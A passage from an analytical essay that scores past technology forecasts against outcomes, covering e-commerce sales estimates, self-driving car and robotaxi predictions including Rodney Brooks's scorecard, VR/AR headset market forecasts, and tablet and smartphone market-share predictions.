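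Growth in poorer countries did not make up the difference in time. At the end of 2000, less than 2% of people in developing countries were online, and the ITU cited affordability, awareness and relevance as limits. Internet News' *Developing Countries To Spur Innovation In E-Commerce, Says Negroponte* (1999) reports that Negroponte repeated his estimate of a billion and said market researchers underestimated the developing world. Over a longer period, he was right to expect growth there. The ITU (2015) counted two billion of the world's 3.2 billion users in developing countries.

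### Online shopping in 2003

Market research firms in the mid-1990s underestimated the growth of online sales. In 1995 Jupiter Communications forecast $3.1 billion of online sales to consumers for 1998, and Forrester forecast $2.3 billion. A 1999 magazine article quoted by Elon University put the actual figure at more than $13 billion, so the forecasts were at most 24% and 18% of it. Estimates of actual 1998 sales varied widely, but even the research firm eMarketer's figure of $4.5 billion for the whole world was well above both forecasts. In 1998 eMarketer forecast worldwide sales of $35.3 billion for 2002, but the U.S. Census Bureau counted $44 billion in the United States alone in 2002.

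The forecasts for 2003 and 2004 came during the internet boom, and most were too high.

| Forecast of US online sales to consumers | Ratio to the Census count of retail sales | Ratio to the same firm's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 1998: $108 billion in 2003 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Jupiter, 1999: $78 billion in 2003 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Forrester, 1999: $184 billion in 2004 | 2.6 | not available |
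| Jupiter, 2000: $86.3 billion in 2003 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Forrester, 2000: $143.8 billion in 2003 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The two columns differ mainly because of travel. The Census Bureau's figure of $56 billion for retail e-commerce in 2003 excludes online travel services, financial brokers and ticket agencies (The Register, 2004). Market researchers usually included travel. Internet News' *B2C Goes From Rags to Riches* gives eMarketer's projection for 2003, made during that year, as $90.1 billion with travel and $58.2 billion without, and Jupiter's as $85.7 billion with travel and $51.7 billion without. Without travel, both projections are close to the Census figure.

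Forrester's 1998 forecast covered travel and all retail goods except cars, according to Internet News' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003*. A rough matching total takes the Census figure of $56 billion, subtracts $10 billion for cars and car parts, and adds about $33 billion for travel. The result is $79 billion, so the forecast was about 1.4 times actual sales. Forrester later put 2003 sales at $95.7 billion, which makes its forecast look better, but the firm had an interest in that result. On either measure, the forecast was useful, because a forecast of no change from Forrester's 1998 estimate of $7.8 billion would have been too low by a factor of ten or more.

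The date on which sales reached $108 billion also depends on the definition. Forrester expected growth of 19% a year from 2003, which would have taken its own total past $108 billion in 2004, a year later than predicted. The U.S. Census Bureau's count, which excludes travel, was $88 billion in 2005, according to *E-commerce 2004*. It was growing by 24% a year, which would take it past $108 billion in 2006, three years later than predicted. Forrester's larger prediction, in *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004*, was more than $184 billion in 2004. The Census total was less than half of that even in 2005.

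Of these forecasts, Jupiter's $78 billion, reported in Internet News' *Holiday Sales Could Lift Online Spending* (1999), has the best claim to being correct. The firm's figures at the time included travel, and its estimate for 2003 with travel was $85.7 billion, so online spending reached the forecast total on schedule.

Forrester's forecast for online shopping in 2003 was already too high at $108 billion, and in less than two years the firm raised it to $143.8 billion. In CNNMoney (2000), Forrester's analyst said 11 million households were expected to start shopping online that year, the biggest increase so far. Jupiter's analyst thought marketing campaigns had created an "almost artificial" jump in buying, ahead of normal changes in behaviour. Jupiter raised its forecast to only $86.3 billion, almost exactly its 2003 estimate if the two figures cover the same goods. Forrester assumed the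 boom's growth rate would continue, while Jupiter treated part of that growth as temporary.

The direction of the error changed within about five years. The 1995 forecasts were too low by a factor of four or more, contrary to the popular rule that people overestimate technology's short-run effects.

### Trade between businesses

Forrester expected online trade between companies to be far larger than sales to consumers. Redmond Channel Partner's *Forrester* (1998) reports its forecast that US business trade on the internet would rise from $43 billion in 1998 to $1.3 trillion in 2003. The Census Bureau's business-to-business total for 2003 was $1.573 trillion. On these figures the forecast was a little too low, at 0.83 times the actual total, but much more accurate than Forrester's forecast for consumers.

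The U.S. Census Bureau found $990 billion of electronic sales by manufacturers and wholesalers in 2000, two years after Forrester had estimated internet trade at $43 billion. However, most of the Census total was not internet trade in Forrester's sense. It includes electronic data interchange (EDI), in which firms send each other orders and invoices in a standard format that computers can process. Companies had long done this, often over private networks. In 2003 EDI accounted for 86% of electronic sales by merchant wholesalers, excluding manufacturers' own sales branches. Forrester's estimate was so much smaller than the Census total that it can't have included all EDI trade.

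If 14% of all business-to-business trade was outside EDI, as it was for wholesalers, about $220 billion remains, and the ratio rises to about 6. This estimate is rough because the Census Bureau did not measure EDI's share for manufacturers, and some EDI ran over the internet, so the true ratio could be much lower. But the growth rate also suggests that the forecast was far too high. The official total, excluding sales branches so that the years match, grew by about a quarter between 2000 and 2003, while Forrester had predicted thirtyfold growth in five years.

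When definitions are matched as closely as the data allow, the consumer forecasts were more accurate than the business ones. Forrester's 1998 consumer prediction was about 1.1 to 1.4 times the actual figure. The likely reason for the difference is that companies could already send orders electronically, so they gained less than shoppers did by moving to the web.

Forrester later announced a higher business forecast too, of $1.8 trillion for 2003. The Census total reached $1.821 trillion in 2004, a year later than forecast. By the rough estimate that excludes electronic data interchange (EDI), the forecast was about eight times too high. The Census Bureau's figures don't show when trade outside EDI passed either forecast.

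Negroponte benefited from the same ambiguity. In 1999 he recalled having predicted about $1 trillion of online commerce by the end of 2000. The Census figure for that year was $990 billion in the United States alone, but it is that close to his prediction only because it includes trade over older private networks.

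## How did the predictions of self-driving cars by 2020 turn out?

The meaning of "self-driving car" changed before many of the predictions came due. In the 2010s the term usually meant a car that a family could own and that would drive them wherever they asked, with no human driver, on board or remote. Today people mostly use it for robotaxis, which passengers hail through an app. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes this change in his yearly review of technology predictions, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

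The review includes a 2017 chart of 20 predictions by major executives, each with a target date. Eighteen were due by 2025, the earliest about seven years ago. Brooks found that none had come true, either on time or since. The executives had withdrawn some of them.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts one to five years ahead succeeded 38% of the time. At that rate, eighteen independent predictions would all miss about once in 5,000 tries. But these predictions weren't independent, since they all rested on the belief that the remaining engineering problems were small. They also aren't a random sample, because Brooks presents the chart as a reminder of the hype. A scorer with a looser definition of "self-driving" would probably call some of the eighteen late rather than unfulfilled.

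The sentence "cars will drive themselves by 2020" shows how much the definition matters. On the four readings set out earlier, it fared like this:

| Reading | By the end of 2020 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a car completes ordinary trips on public roads with no human help | Only in a small area | Usually, where Waymo operates |
| Availability: people in at least one city can hail a robotaxi | Yes, barely | Yes, in 15 US cities |
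| Adoption: one car journey in ten has no human driver | No | No, by a factor of 30 or more |
| Consequence: taxi drivers are out of work, or families stop owning cars | No | No |

The prediction came true if it meant that the public would be able to ride in self-driving cars somewhere by the end of 2020. In October of that year Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. If the prediction meant that self-driving cars would be widely used, it is still far from coming true. Even if each of the 348 million people in the United States made only one car journey a week, self-driving cars would have to provide about 35 million rides a week to account for a tenth of those journeys. Waymo was providing a little over 400,000 a week in February 2026.

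Tesla missed even targets set only a few months ahead. It started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025 with 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. Brooks reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October that the fleet would grow to 500 that year, but by November spoke only of doubling it. If Tesla did reach 60 cars, the October target was more than eight times too high. Musk also wanted the service to be in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but it was not operating in any of them.

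### Robotaxis in late 2026

*Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026 and listed 15 more as "up next". Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

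The most detailed figures come from California, where companies must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026) used them in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to show that Waymo provided about 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, or 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous weekly peak in April.

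The evidence on Waymo's predictions about its own growth is mixed. It kept its promise to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025. In February 2026, when it operated in six metropolitan areas, it said new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added about nine, all in the United States, which is less than half the planned number with two months left. Its fleet plan is more ambitious. Estimates that Brooks quotes for August 2025 add up to about 1,840 cars, so the fleet slightly more than doubled in 14 months. Waymo now plans to multiply it by five in about the same time.

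Other companies have done less well. Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major US city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise did not fully disclose what happened. General Motors suspended the service late that year and shut Cruise down in December 2024. Amazon's Zoox serves small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In China, the search company Baidu began charging for rides with nobody in the driver's seat in 2022, in Wuhan and Chongqing.

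Tesla's mileage without a monitor in the car is growing fast from a low base. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported in August that the Austin cars seemed to be running without human supervisors. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that the fleet had driven one million miles without a monitor in the car by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that Waymo is about 200 million miles ahead. By late October Tesla was also operating in Houston, where it had missed Musk's end-of-2025 target by at most ten months.

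Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. That was down from about 10 in the previous quarter and was the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. The commission counts any contact, however minor, so these rates can't be compared with police statistics on human drivers, who seldom report minor collisions. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and put them back at the end of July.

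### Why it took longer

A self-driving car that handles ordinary traffic well still meets rare situations its designers did not prepare it for. Brooks describes a lorry parked outside his house on a steep San Francisco street in November 2025, with a nine-foot load sticking out from its back. A Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked at it to make it back up. He argues that a human driver would have seen the problem and turned round.

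A situation that is rare for one car can also affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had enough staff for a normal day, when these requests come at different times. That day its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came faster than the staff could answer them. Cars blocked junctions while they waited, until Waymo paused the service.

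Executives who promised in the mid-2010s that driverless cars would arrive by 2020 had no way to show by then that the cars were safer than human drivers, because serious crashes are so rare. Americans have roughly one road death for every 80 million miles. If robotaxis were equally dangerous, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* million miles would be e^(−*n*/80), which falls below 5% only at about 240 million miles. A company would have to drive that far without a death to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that its cars are safer. A hundred test cars each covering 50,000 miles a year would need 48 years. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 and at that pace would need less than two years.

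Minor collisions provide evidence sooner, but a short record still proves little. In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI said that its unsupervised cars had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At Waymo's California rate, a fleet would average about 2.3 contacts of any kind over that distance, and would have none about one time in ten by luck. "Notable" presumably excludes the smallest bumps, which makes a clean record even less surprising.

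**City-by-city launches.** Waymo cannot simply switch its service on everywhere. It starts in a new city by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, as it planned to do in Germany according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). San Diego illustrates the later stages:

- In early July 2026 Waymo was preparing to remove the human supervisors from its cars there, as Holt (2026), in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, reported.
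- In mid-August California approved the expansion, which also covered Sacramento and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*.
- On 1 September Waymo launched the service, along with those in Tampa and Denver, as Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, noted.
- On 14 October it opened the service to anyone with the app, as announced in Waymo's *From the road* (2026).
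- Late that month it extended the area north to La Jolla, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

The last stages took under four months, and Waymo can work on several cities in parallel. But each city needs its own preparation, and some have new conditions. Brooks noted in January 2026 that Waymo had made no promises about cities with regular heavy snow. Denver is such a city, and its first winter with the service has just begun.

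Part of the financial case for robotaxis was that they would save the driver's wages, but they need other workers. Brooks lists agents whom passengers can call, staff who give instructions to stuck cars, and casual workers who earn about $20 a job through an app called Honk for tasks such as closing doors that passengers left open. In Hubbard's data, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. The number of stops grew with total miles driven, 47.9% of which carried no passenger. The cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride, while the average ride was 4.25 miles long.

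Brooks thinks that how often people must intervene will determine whether robotaxis make money. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* thought the costs of buying and maintaining the car mattered more. The commenter put Waymo's converted Jaguars at more than $150,000 each and the next model at a reported $75,000.

A rough calculation favours the commenter. If a helper spends five minutes on each stop and earns $30 an hour, four stops per 100 rides cost about 10 cents a ride. The true figure is higher because this leaves out cleaners, tow trucks and the time staff spend waiting for calls, but recovering an extra $75,000 per car would take far more per ride. At the commenter's prices, the 16,000 cars Waymo wants to add would cost $1.2 billion as the newer model, the Ojai, or $2.4 billion as Jaguars. Waymo had only about 300 Ojais in service in August 2026, according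 to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

Waymo still depends on investors. The Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, though some of that loss came from Alphabet's other ventures. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October.

### A sceptic's dates

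Brooks made his own predictions on 1 January 2018, when many executives still expected driverless cars within a few years. Each has a date, in most cases "no earlier than" a given year, and he promised to review them every January until 2050. The table lists the main ones about cars, with a verdict on each under two definitions of "driverless".

| Prediction of January 2018 | No earlier than | If remote helpers are allowed | If they are not |
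|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless "taxi" service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Missed by under three months, if the Phoenix suburbs count | Held |
| A freeway lane where driverless cars communicate and drive closer together, faster than people may | 2024 | Held | Held |
| Such taxi services in 10 major US cities, with cars "also used with drivers at other times" | 2025 | Held | Held |
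| The taxi service "in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities" | 2028 | Likely to hold | Likely to hold |
| Driverless taxis that collect passengers and drop them wherever they ask, even if only within part of one big city | 2032 | Missed by about eight years | Holds so far |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 | Very likely to hold | Very likely to hold |

Brooks also predicted that the ban would happen by 2031, but now thinks that prediction is in grave danger of failing. A separate prediction was that battery-electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Some readers were offended by its pessimism, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

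In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and in mid-2026 he declared this correct, 18 months early. He expected Waymo to grow from five cities to ten in 2026 and saw no way for it to grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo grew faster than he expected, reaching 15 cities by the end of October 2026. But to reach 50 by the end of 2027, it would have to add 35 more in 14 months, more than twice its 2026 pace, and the 15 cities on its "up next" list would bring it only to 30. The prediction will therefore probably hold, though it is less secure if scorers count suburbs. Mesa and Chandler, outside Phoenix, are among the 100 biggest US cities, so one launch in a metropolitan area can add several to the count.

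These results look better than the executives' partly because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes too soon. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every technology would have a nearly perfect record but no useful foresight. Brooks was cautious in the way that won Caplan his bets, yet he says he was still a little too optimistic on the whole, because many things have taken even longer than he thought. That kind of error can't make a "no earlier than" prediction wrong. His dates deserve credit because they were near enough that they could have proved wrong, and because they contradicted what well-informed people in the industry were saying.

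Brooks's cautious predictions have been less accurate for Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was not on a path to a real service, and that its planned car without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. Eight months later, Tesla held an event in Austin for that car, the Cybercab, and TechRadar reported that it was on the roads. In his mid-2026 post, Brooks maintained that every Tesla robotaxi had a person inside it or in a car right behind. Tesla's figures for miles without a monitor on board don't rule this out, because a person could have been following in another car.

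### Does a car with remote helpers count as driverless?

The definition matters most for Brooks's 2032 prediction. On 1 January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a San Francisco service that looked and felt like what he had predicted, eight years early. Rather than accept this as a miss, he introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where something seems to have happened but the achievement differs from what everyone expected. In the mid-2026 post he defended the category, writing that people might be happy with what companies delivered but that it was not what the companies had promised. Because they had promised cars that drove themselves, he claims he was right to predict that such cars would take longer.

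Critics in the Hacker News thread called this "rules lawyering". One of them, bhelkey, objected that Brooks refused to count Waymo and Zoox as self-driving because of a small amount of human involvement, and that he had also added conditions to a prediction about home robots after the fact. As evidence, bhelkey cited 2024 reports to California, in which Waymo's cars drove about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" and Zoox's about 28,000.

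A commenter who claimed to have worked on such systems replied that the companies were the ones doing the lawyering. A disengagement means the car has fully returned to manual control. It does not count when a remote employee tells a car to pull over or ignore a dead traffic light, and companies closely guard how often this happens. Cruise's cars had reportedly needed help about every five miles. bhelkey then agreed that such a car would not qualify, and that Waymo's cars would not either if they needed help every 10 to 20 minutes.

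Another defender argued that Brooks had always meant cars that could go anywhere in any conditions (level 5 in industry terms). Brooks actually wrote that the term had implied level 4, which allows limits on area and weather but requires no human to take over. The defender accepted the correction.

The California figures now allow a rough test of bhelkey's 20-minute threshold. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance about once every 206 miles, which is about ten hours of driving at an average of 20 miles an hour. These stops were also much rarer than the "every few miles" that Brooks described in January as the general belief about robotaxis. The commission's number may leave out advice that a car receives while still moving, so the true interval could be shorter, but it would have to be at least 30 times shorter to fail the test.

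Brooks's best argument doesn't depend on how often Waymo's cars need human help. A service that needs people on call is a different business from one that doesn't, and the San Francisco power cut showed that it can fail in a different way. He also objects to counting Waymo because the prediction required arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. After two dozen rides in 2025, he still found that Waymo chose where to collect him and rarely stopped right at his house.

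But Brooks has not used the same definition of "driverless" for every prediction. For the 50-city prediction he used a looser one that allowed remote operators and excluded only cars with a safety driver in a front seat. By that definition Waymo's San Francisco service is driverless, and only the detail about pick-up points keeps the 2032 prediction from being wrong. Brooks wrote "driverless" in 2018 without mentioning remote help, so a fair scorer should report the results under both definitions rather than let him choose one for each prediction.

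There is a similar dispute about flying cars. Brooks predicted that no US resident, however rich, would be able to buy one before 2036. He defined a flying car as a vehicle that can both drive on roads and fly, so he doesn't count the wheelless electric multi-rotor aircraft that companies now call flying cars. One commenter thought a California firm, Alef, had already disproved the prediction by starting to manufacture a car that flies. Another replied that no video showed it changing from a car into an aircraft.

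One commenter suggested using prediction markets, where the forecaster does not judge the outcome. That would remove the conflict of interest, but someone would still have to define "driverless" before the market opened. Self-scoring has distorted Brooks's record less than Kurzweil's. For cars, the choice of definition changes the verdict on the predictions for 2021 and 2032 but not on the other four in the table.

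## Did virtual reality sell as forecast?

Headset sales are easier to define than driverless journeys, so the accuracy of virtual reality (VR) forecasts is less open to dispute. A VR headset covers the wearer's eyes with screens that show an artificial scene. Augmented reality (AR) devices are see-through and add images to the wearer's surroundings. After Facebook agreed in 2014 to buy the headset maker Oculus for $2 billion, research firms and banks began to publish forecasts of how widely people would adopt both.

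### The forecasts for 2020

Merel (2015), in *Augmented And Virtual Reality To Hit $150 Billion, Disrupting Mobile By 2020*, put AR revenue in 2020 at about $120 billion and VR revenue at $30 billion. Merel, who ran the consultancy Digi-Capital, admitted that the market had little track record to analyse. He hedged with "could" in the text but not in the title, and Gaudiosi's (2015) *Fortune* article was titled *How augmented reality and virtual reality will generate $150 billion in revenue*.

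Nine months later Digi-Capital cut the total to $120 billion. Advanced Television's *VR revenue could be $120bn by 2020* (2016) attributes the cut to AR devices, most of which now looked likely to reach consumers around 2017 instead of 2016. Digi-Capital pushed its AR forecast back by 12 months, which removed $30 billion, and did not change its VR forecast.

In April 2016 the market research firm IDC (2016) forecast shipments of 9.6 million VR headsets that year and more than 110 million AR and VR headsets in 2020. In August, IDC's *Worldwide Revenues for Augmented and Virtual Reality Forecast to Reach $162 Billion* (2016) forecast that total revenue would rise from $5.2 billion in 2016 to over $162 billion in 2020. By December IDC had lowered its forecast for 2020 shipments to 76 million. Gibson's *IDC predicts worldwide shipments of devices like Microsoft HoloLens* reports a later forecast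 of almost 100 million for 2021.

IDC's VR shipment counts included "screenless viewers", which are holders that turn a phone into a headset. According to THE Journal's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Shipments to Double Each Year Through 2020* (2017), IDC put 2016 shipments at 10.1 million and expected the cheaper devices to keep leading in volume. But that starting figure included phone holders from Samsung and Google, which both companies had given up on by 2020.

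Sales fell far short of forecasts, according to IDC's later data. In March 2022, the firm reported that 11.2 million headsets shipped in 2021, 92% more than the year before, which implies about 5.8 million in 2020. In November 2020, it estimated that year's total AR and VR spending at about $12 billion.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digi-Capital, April 2015: revenue in 2020 | $150 billion | About $12 billion | 12 |
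| Digi-Capital, January 2016: revenue in 2020 | $120 billion | About $12 billion | 10 |
| IDC, April 2016: headsets in 2020 | 110 million | 5.8 million | 19 |
| IDC, August 2016: revenue in 2020 | $162 billion | About $12 billion | 13 |
| IDC, December 2016: headsets in 2020 | 76 million | 5.8 million | 13 |
| IDC, 2017: headsets in 2021 | Almost 100 million | 11.2 million | 9 |

The revenue ratios are rougher than the others because Digi-Capital and IDC defined the market differently, but no plausible definition would close a tenfold gap. A no-change forecast of 10.1 million headsets for 2020 would have been only 1.7 times too high.

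Annual headset shipments did not exceed their 2021 level in later years. IDC (2024) reported a fall of 23.5% in 2023 and forecast a rise of 44.2% to 9.7 million in 2024. These figures imply shipments of about 6.7 million in 2023 and 8.8 million in 2022. Even the shortest forecasts were too high. On 20 December 2023, IDC's *AR/VR Headset Market Forecast to Decline 8.3% in 2023* (2023) put that year's total at 8.1 million, about 20% more than the implied figure.

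Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), said at the company's VR conference in October 2017 that he wanted to get a billion people into virtual reality. He gave no date, so this was an aim and can't be judged right or wrong as a forecast. At the 2022 sales rate of 8.8 million headsets a year, reaching a billion people would take more than a century, even if nobody bought a replacement.

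### Goldman Sachs's three scenarios

In January 2016 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published a forecast for 2025. Its horizon of almost ten years is longer than that of a five-year prediction, but the bank showed more of its working than the other forecasters did. It offered three scenarios for yearly revenue:

| Scenario | Hardware | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated uptake | $110 billion | $72 billion | $182 billion |
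| Base case | $45 billion | $35 billion | $80 billion |
| Delayed uptake | $15 billion | $8 billion | $23 billion |

The hardware figures covered only head-mounted displays, and the base case had people buying 125 million of them in 2025. Shipments that year were almost certainly below 10 million. They were below that level in 2022 and 2023, and the accounts of Meta, the largest seller, suggest a further fall. Even 10 million headsets at an average of $500 would bring in only $5 billion, so the base case was at least 12 times too high on units and 9 times too high on hardware revenue. The revenue forecast was at least 3 times too high in the slow scenario and at least 22 times too high in the fast one.

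Even in Goldman Sachs's slow scenario, with delayed uptake, the headset market would be slightly bigger than the market for game consoles, which the bank's chart put at $14 billion a year. The bank pointed out that it assumed much slower adoption than smartphones or tablets had seen, but those are two of the fastest-selling devices in history. The chart had no line for a product that most people tried once and then stopped using.

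A range like this can be scored on whether the outcome fell inside it, and hardware revenue did not. Each scenario can also be given its own forecast ratio, but the set as a whole can't have a Brier score without probabilities. Suppose the bank had given the slow, central and fast scenarios probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, and a scorer counted the slow one as the outcome because it was nearest. The score on Brier's original scale would be 1.04. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, it would be 0.26, which is far better, even though the dollar figures would be the same. Nor can anyone say whether the range was too narrow without knowing whether it was meant to contain the outcome half the time or nine times in ten.

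Scenarios also let readers choose which total to treat as the forecast. Goldman Sachs' public summary, *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016), presented the $80 billion as what its analyst "expects". Next TV's *Virtual Reality's $182 Billion Future* put the most optimistic total in its title. Calling the forecast a success because the slow scenario came closest would also be choosing one total, but after the results were known.

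### How one wrong number multiplies

Market forecasts of this type start with the number of people who might use a product and the share of them who will, which together give the installed base, or number of devices in use. Dividing the base by the years a device lasts gives yearly sales, and multiplying those sales by the price gives hardware revenue. Multiplying the base by each user's yearly spending on software gives software revenue.

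Goldman Sachs forecast hardware revenue of $45 billion from 125 million headsets, which implies a price of $360. It expected games to bring in $11.6 billion from 216 million players, or about $54 each, and engineering software to bring in $4.7 billion from 3.2 million users, or nearly $1,500 each. Merel arrived at the larger AR figure by assuming that AR's potential market was similar to that for smartphones and tablets, with hundreds of millions of users paying smartphone-like prices.

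In an invented example, 20% of a billion possible users own a headset, each headset costs $360 and lasts four years, and owners spend $54 a year on software.

| | 20% own one | 2% own one |
|---|---|---|
| Headsets in use | 200 million | 20 million |
| Headsets sold per year | 50 million | 5 million |
| Hardware revenue | $18 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Software revenue | $10.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
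| Total | $28.8 billion | $2.9 billion |

Every later line depends on the ownership share, so a tenfold error in it becomes a tenfold error in the total. If the price turned out to be $300 instead of $360, the total in the first column would fall by only about a tenth. Yet analysts can research price best, and they have no ownership data for a new product.

The error can be worse than tenfold, because the parts affect one another. Studios make fewer games for 20 million owners than for 200 million, so owners have less to buy and other people have less reason to get a headset. This is the reverse of Forrester's spiral, in which shoppers attract retailers.

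### Headsets in 2026

Reality Labs, Meta's headset and glasses division, had revenue of $2.2 billion and an operating loss of $19.2 billion in 2025, according to Meta (2026). TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put the division's total losses by mid-2026 at nearly $88 billion.

Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reported that the division's revenue fell 6% to $443 million in the third quarter because Meta sold fewer Quest headsets. The division lost another $4.13 billion. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs" in VR. Its next device, a pair of VR glasses that weighs about 100 grams and connects by cable to a separate computer, will go on sale in spring 2027 for $1,299.99. Meta expects the division's loss to shrink to about $15 billion that year as it moves spending to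 AI.

Apple released the $3,499 Vision Pro in February 2024. IDC expected the headset to raise awareness of the technology but thought it too expensive for most people. Apple doesn't publish Vision Pro sales, and outside estimates for the first year were below half a million units. Sales at that level could add perhaps $1.7 billion to a year's hardware revenue, too little to change the verdict on any of the forecasts.

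### Do smart glasses rescue the forecasts?

Glasses with a camera, speakers and a voice assistant have sold much better. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses with Meta, reported in its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) that it sold more than 7 million in 2025. UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* (2026) compares that with 2 million from October 2023 to February 2025. Reality Labs' revenue rose by only 3% in 2025, while sales of glasses more than tripled. This suggests that headset revenue fell, although EssilorLuxottica also takes a share of the income from glasses.

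KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* reported in October 2026 that sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses were growing more slowly than earlier in the year. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables still grew by 20%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026), but that category includes its hearing glasses.

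Most of these glasses don't count under the wording of the forecasts. Goldman Sachs limited its hardware forecast to head-mounted displays, and most smart glasses sold in 2025 had no display. Meta didn't start selling its first model with a display, priced at $799, until that September. IDC's 2016 categories don't cover glasses without displays either.

A lenient scorer could count the glasses too. Adding 7 million pairs to a generous estimate of 10 million headsets makes 17 million devices, and the base case of 125 million is still about 7 times that. At about $300 a pair, the glasses add some $2 billion, bringing hardware revenue to about $7 billion, half the slow scenario's forecast.

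Merel deserves credit for arguing that VR was mainly for the living room, while people could wear AR devices anywhere, and that this would matter more than immersion. He also named privacy as an obstacle, and in 2026 European data protection authorities were asking for clearer signs that smart glasses are recording. But he expected people to buy AR devices for the images they add to the world, and most of those that sold first add none.

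### Tablets, Windows phones and the iPhone

Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, predicted at the Comdex trade show in November 2001 that the tablet PC would be the most popular form of PC sold in America within five years. He meant a Windows computer that accepted handwriting. In 2006 such machines made up a few per cent of PC sales at most, so the prediction was clearly wrong.

Apple's iPad, which went on sale in 2010, raises the same question about definitions as smart glasses. If it counts as a tablet PC, tablets overtook notebooks in worldwide unit sales around 2013, about seven years late. But they still trailed notebooks by value in early 2016, when Goldman Sachs's chart put tablets at $63 billion a year, level with desktop computers, and notebooks at $111 billion.

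In March 2011, weeks after the phone maker Nokia agreed to adopt Microsoft's software, IDC forecast that Windows Phone would have 20.9% of the smartphone market in 2015. Its actual share was about 2%, roughly a tenth of the forecast. IDC had given Windows Phone exactly the share it expected Nokia's old system, Symbian, to have in 2011, as though all of Nokia's customers would stay when the software changed.

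Other parts of that forecast were too low. IDC expected Google's Android to have 45% of the market in 2015, but it had just over 80%. Shares must add up to 100%, so overestimating one product's share means underestimating others. That constraint doesn't apply to the size of the market, which IDC also underestimated. In June 2011 it forecast 982 million smartphone shipments for 2015, and manufacturers shipped about 1.43 billion, so the forecast was about 0.7 times the actual number.

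Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, also forecast too low when he dismissed the iPhone in *USA Today* in April 2007. He gave no date and did not define "significant" market share, but he suggested that Apple might get 2% or 3% of all phones sold. Five years later, Apple sold about 136 million iPhones, or 8% of phones sold worldwide. Ballmer had objected to a price of $500 even with a contract and, like Stoll on internet payments, treated a real obstacle as permanent. Apple cut the price within months, and by July 2008 a new model cost $199 with a contract.

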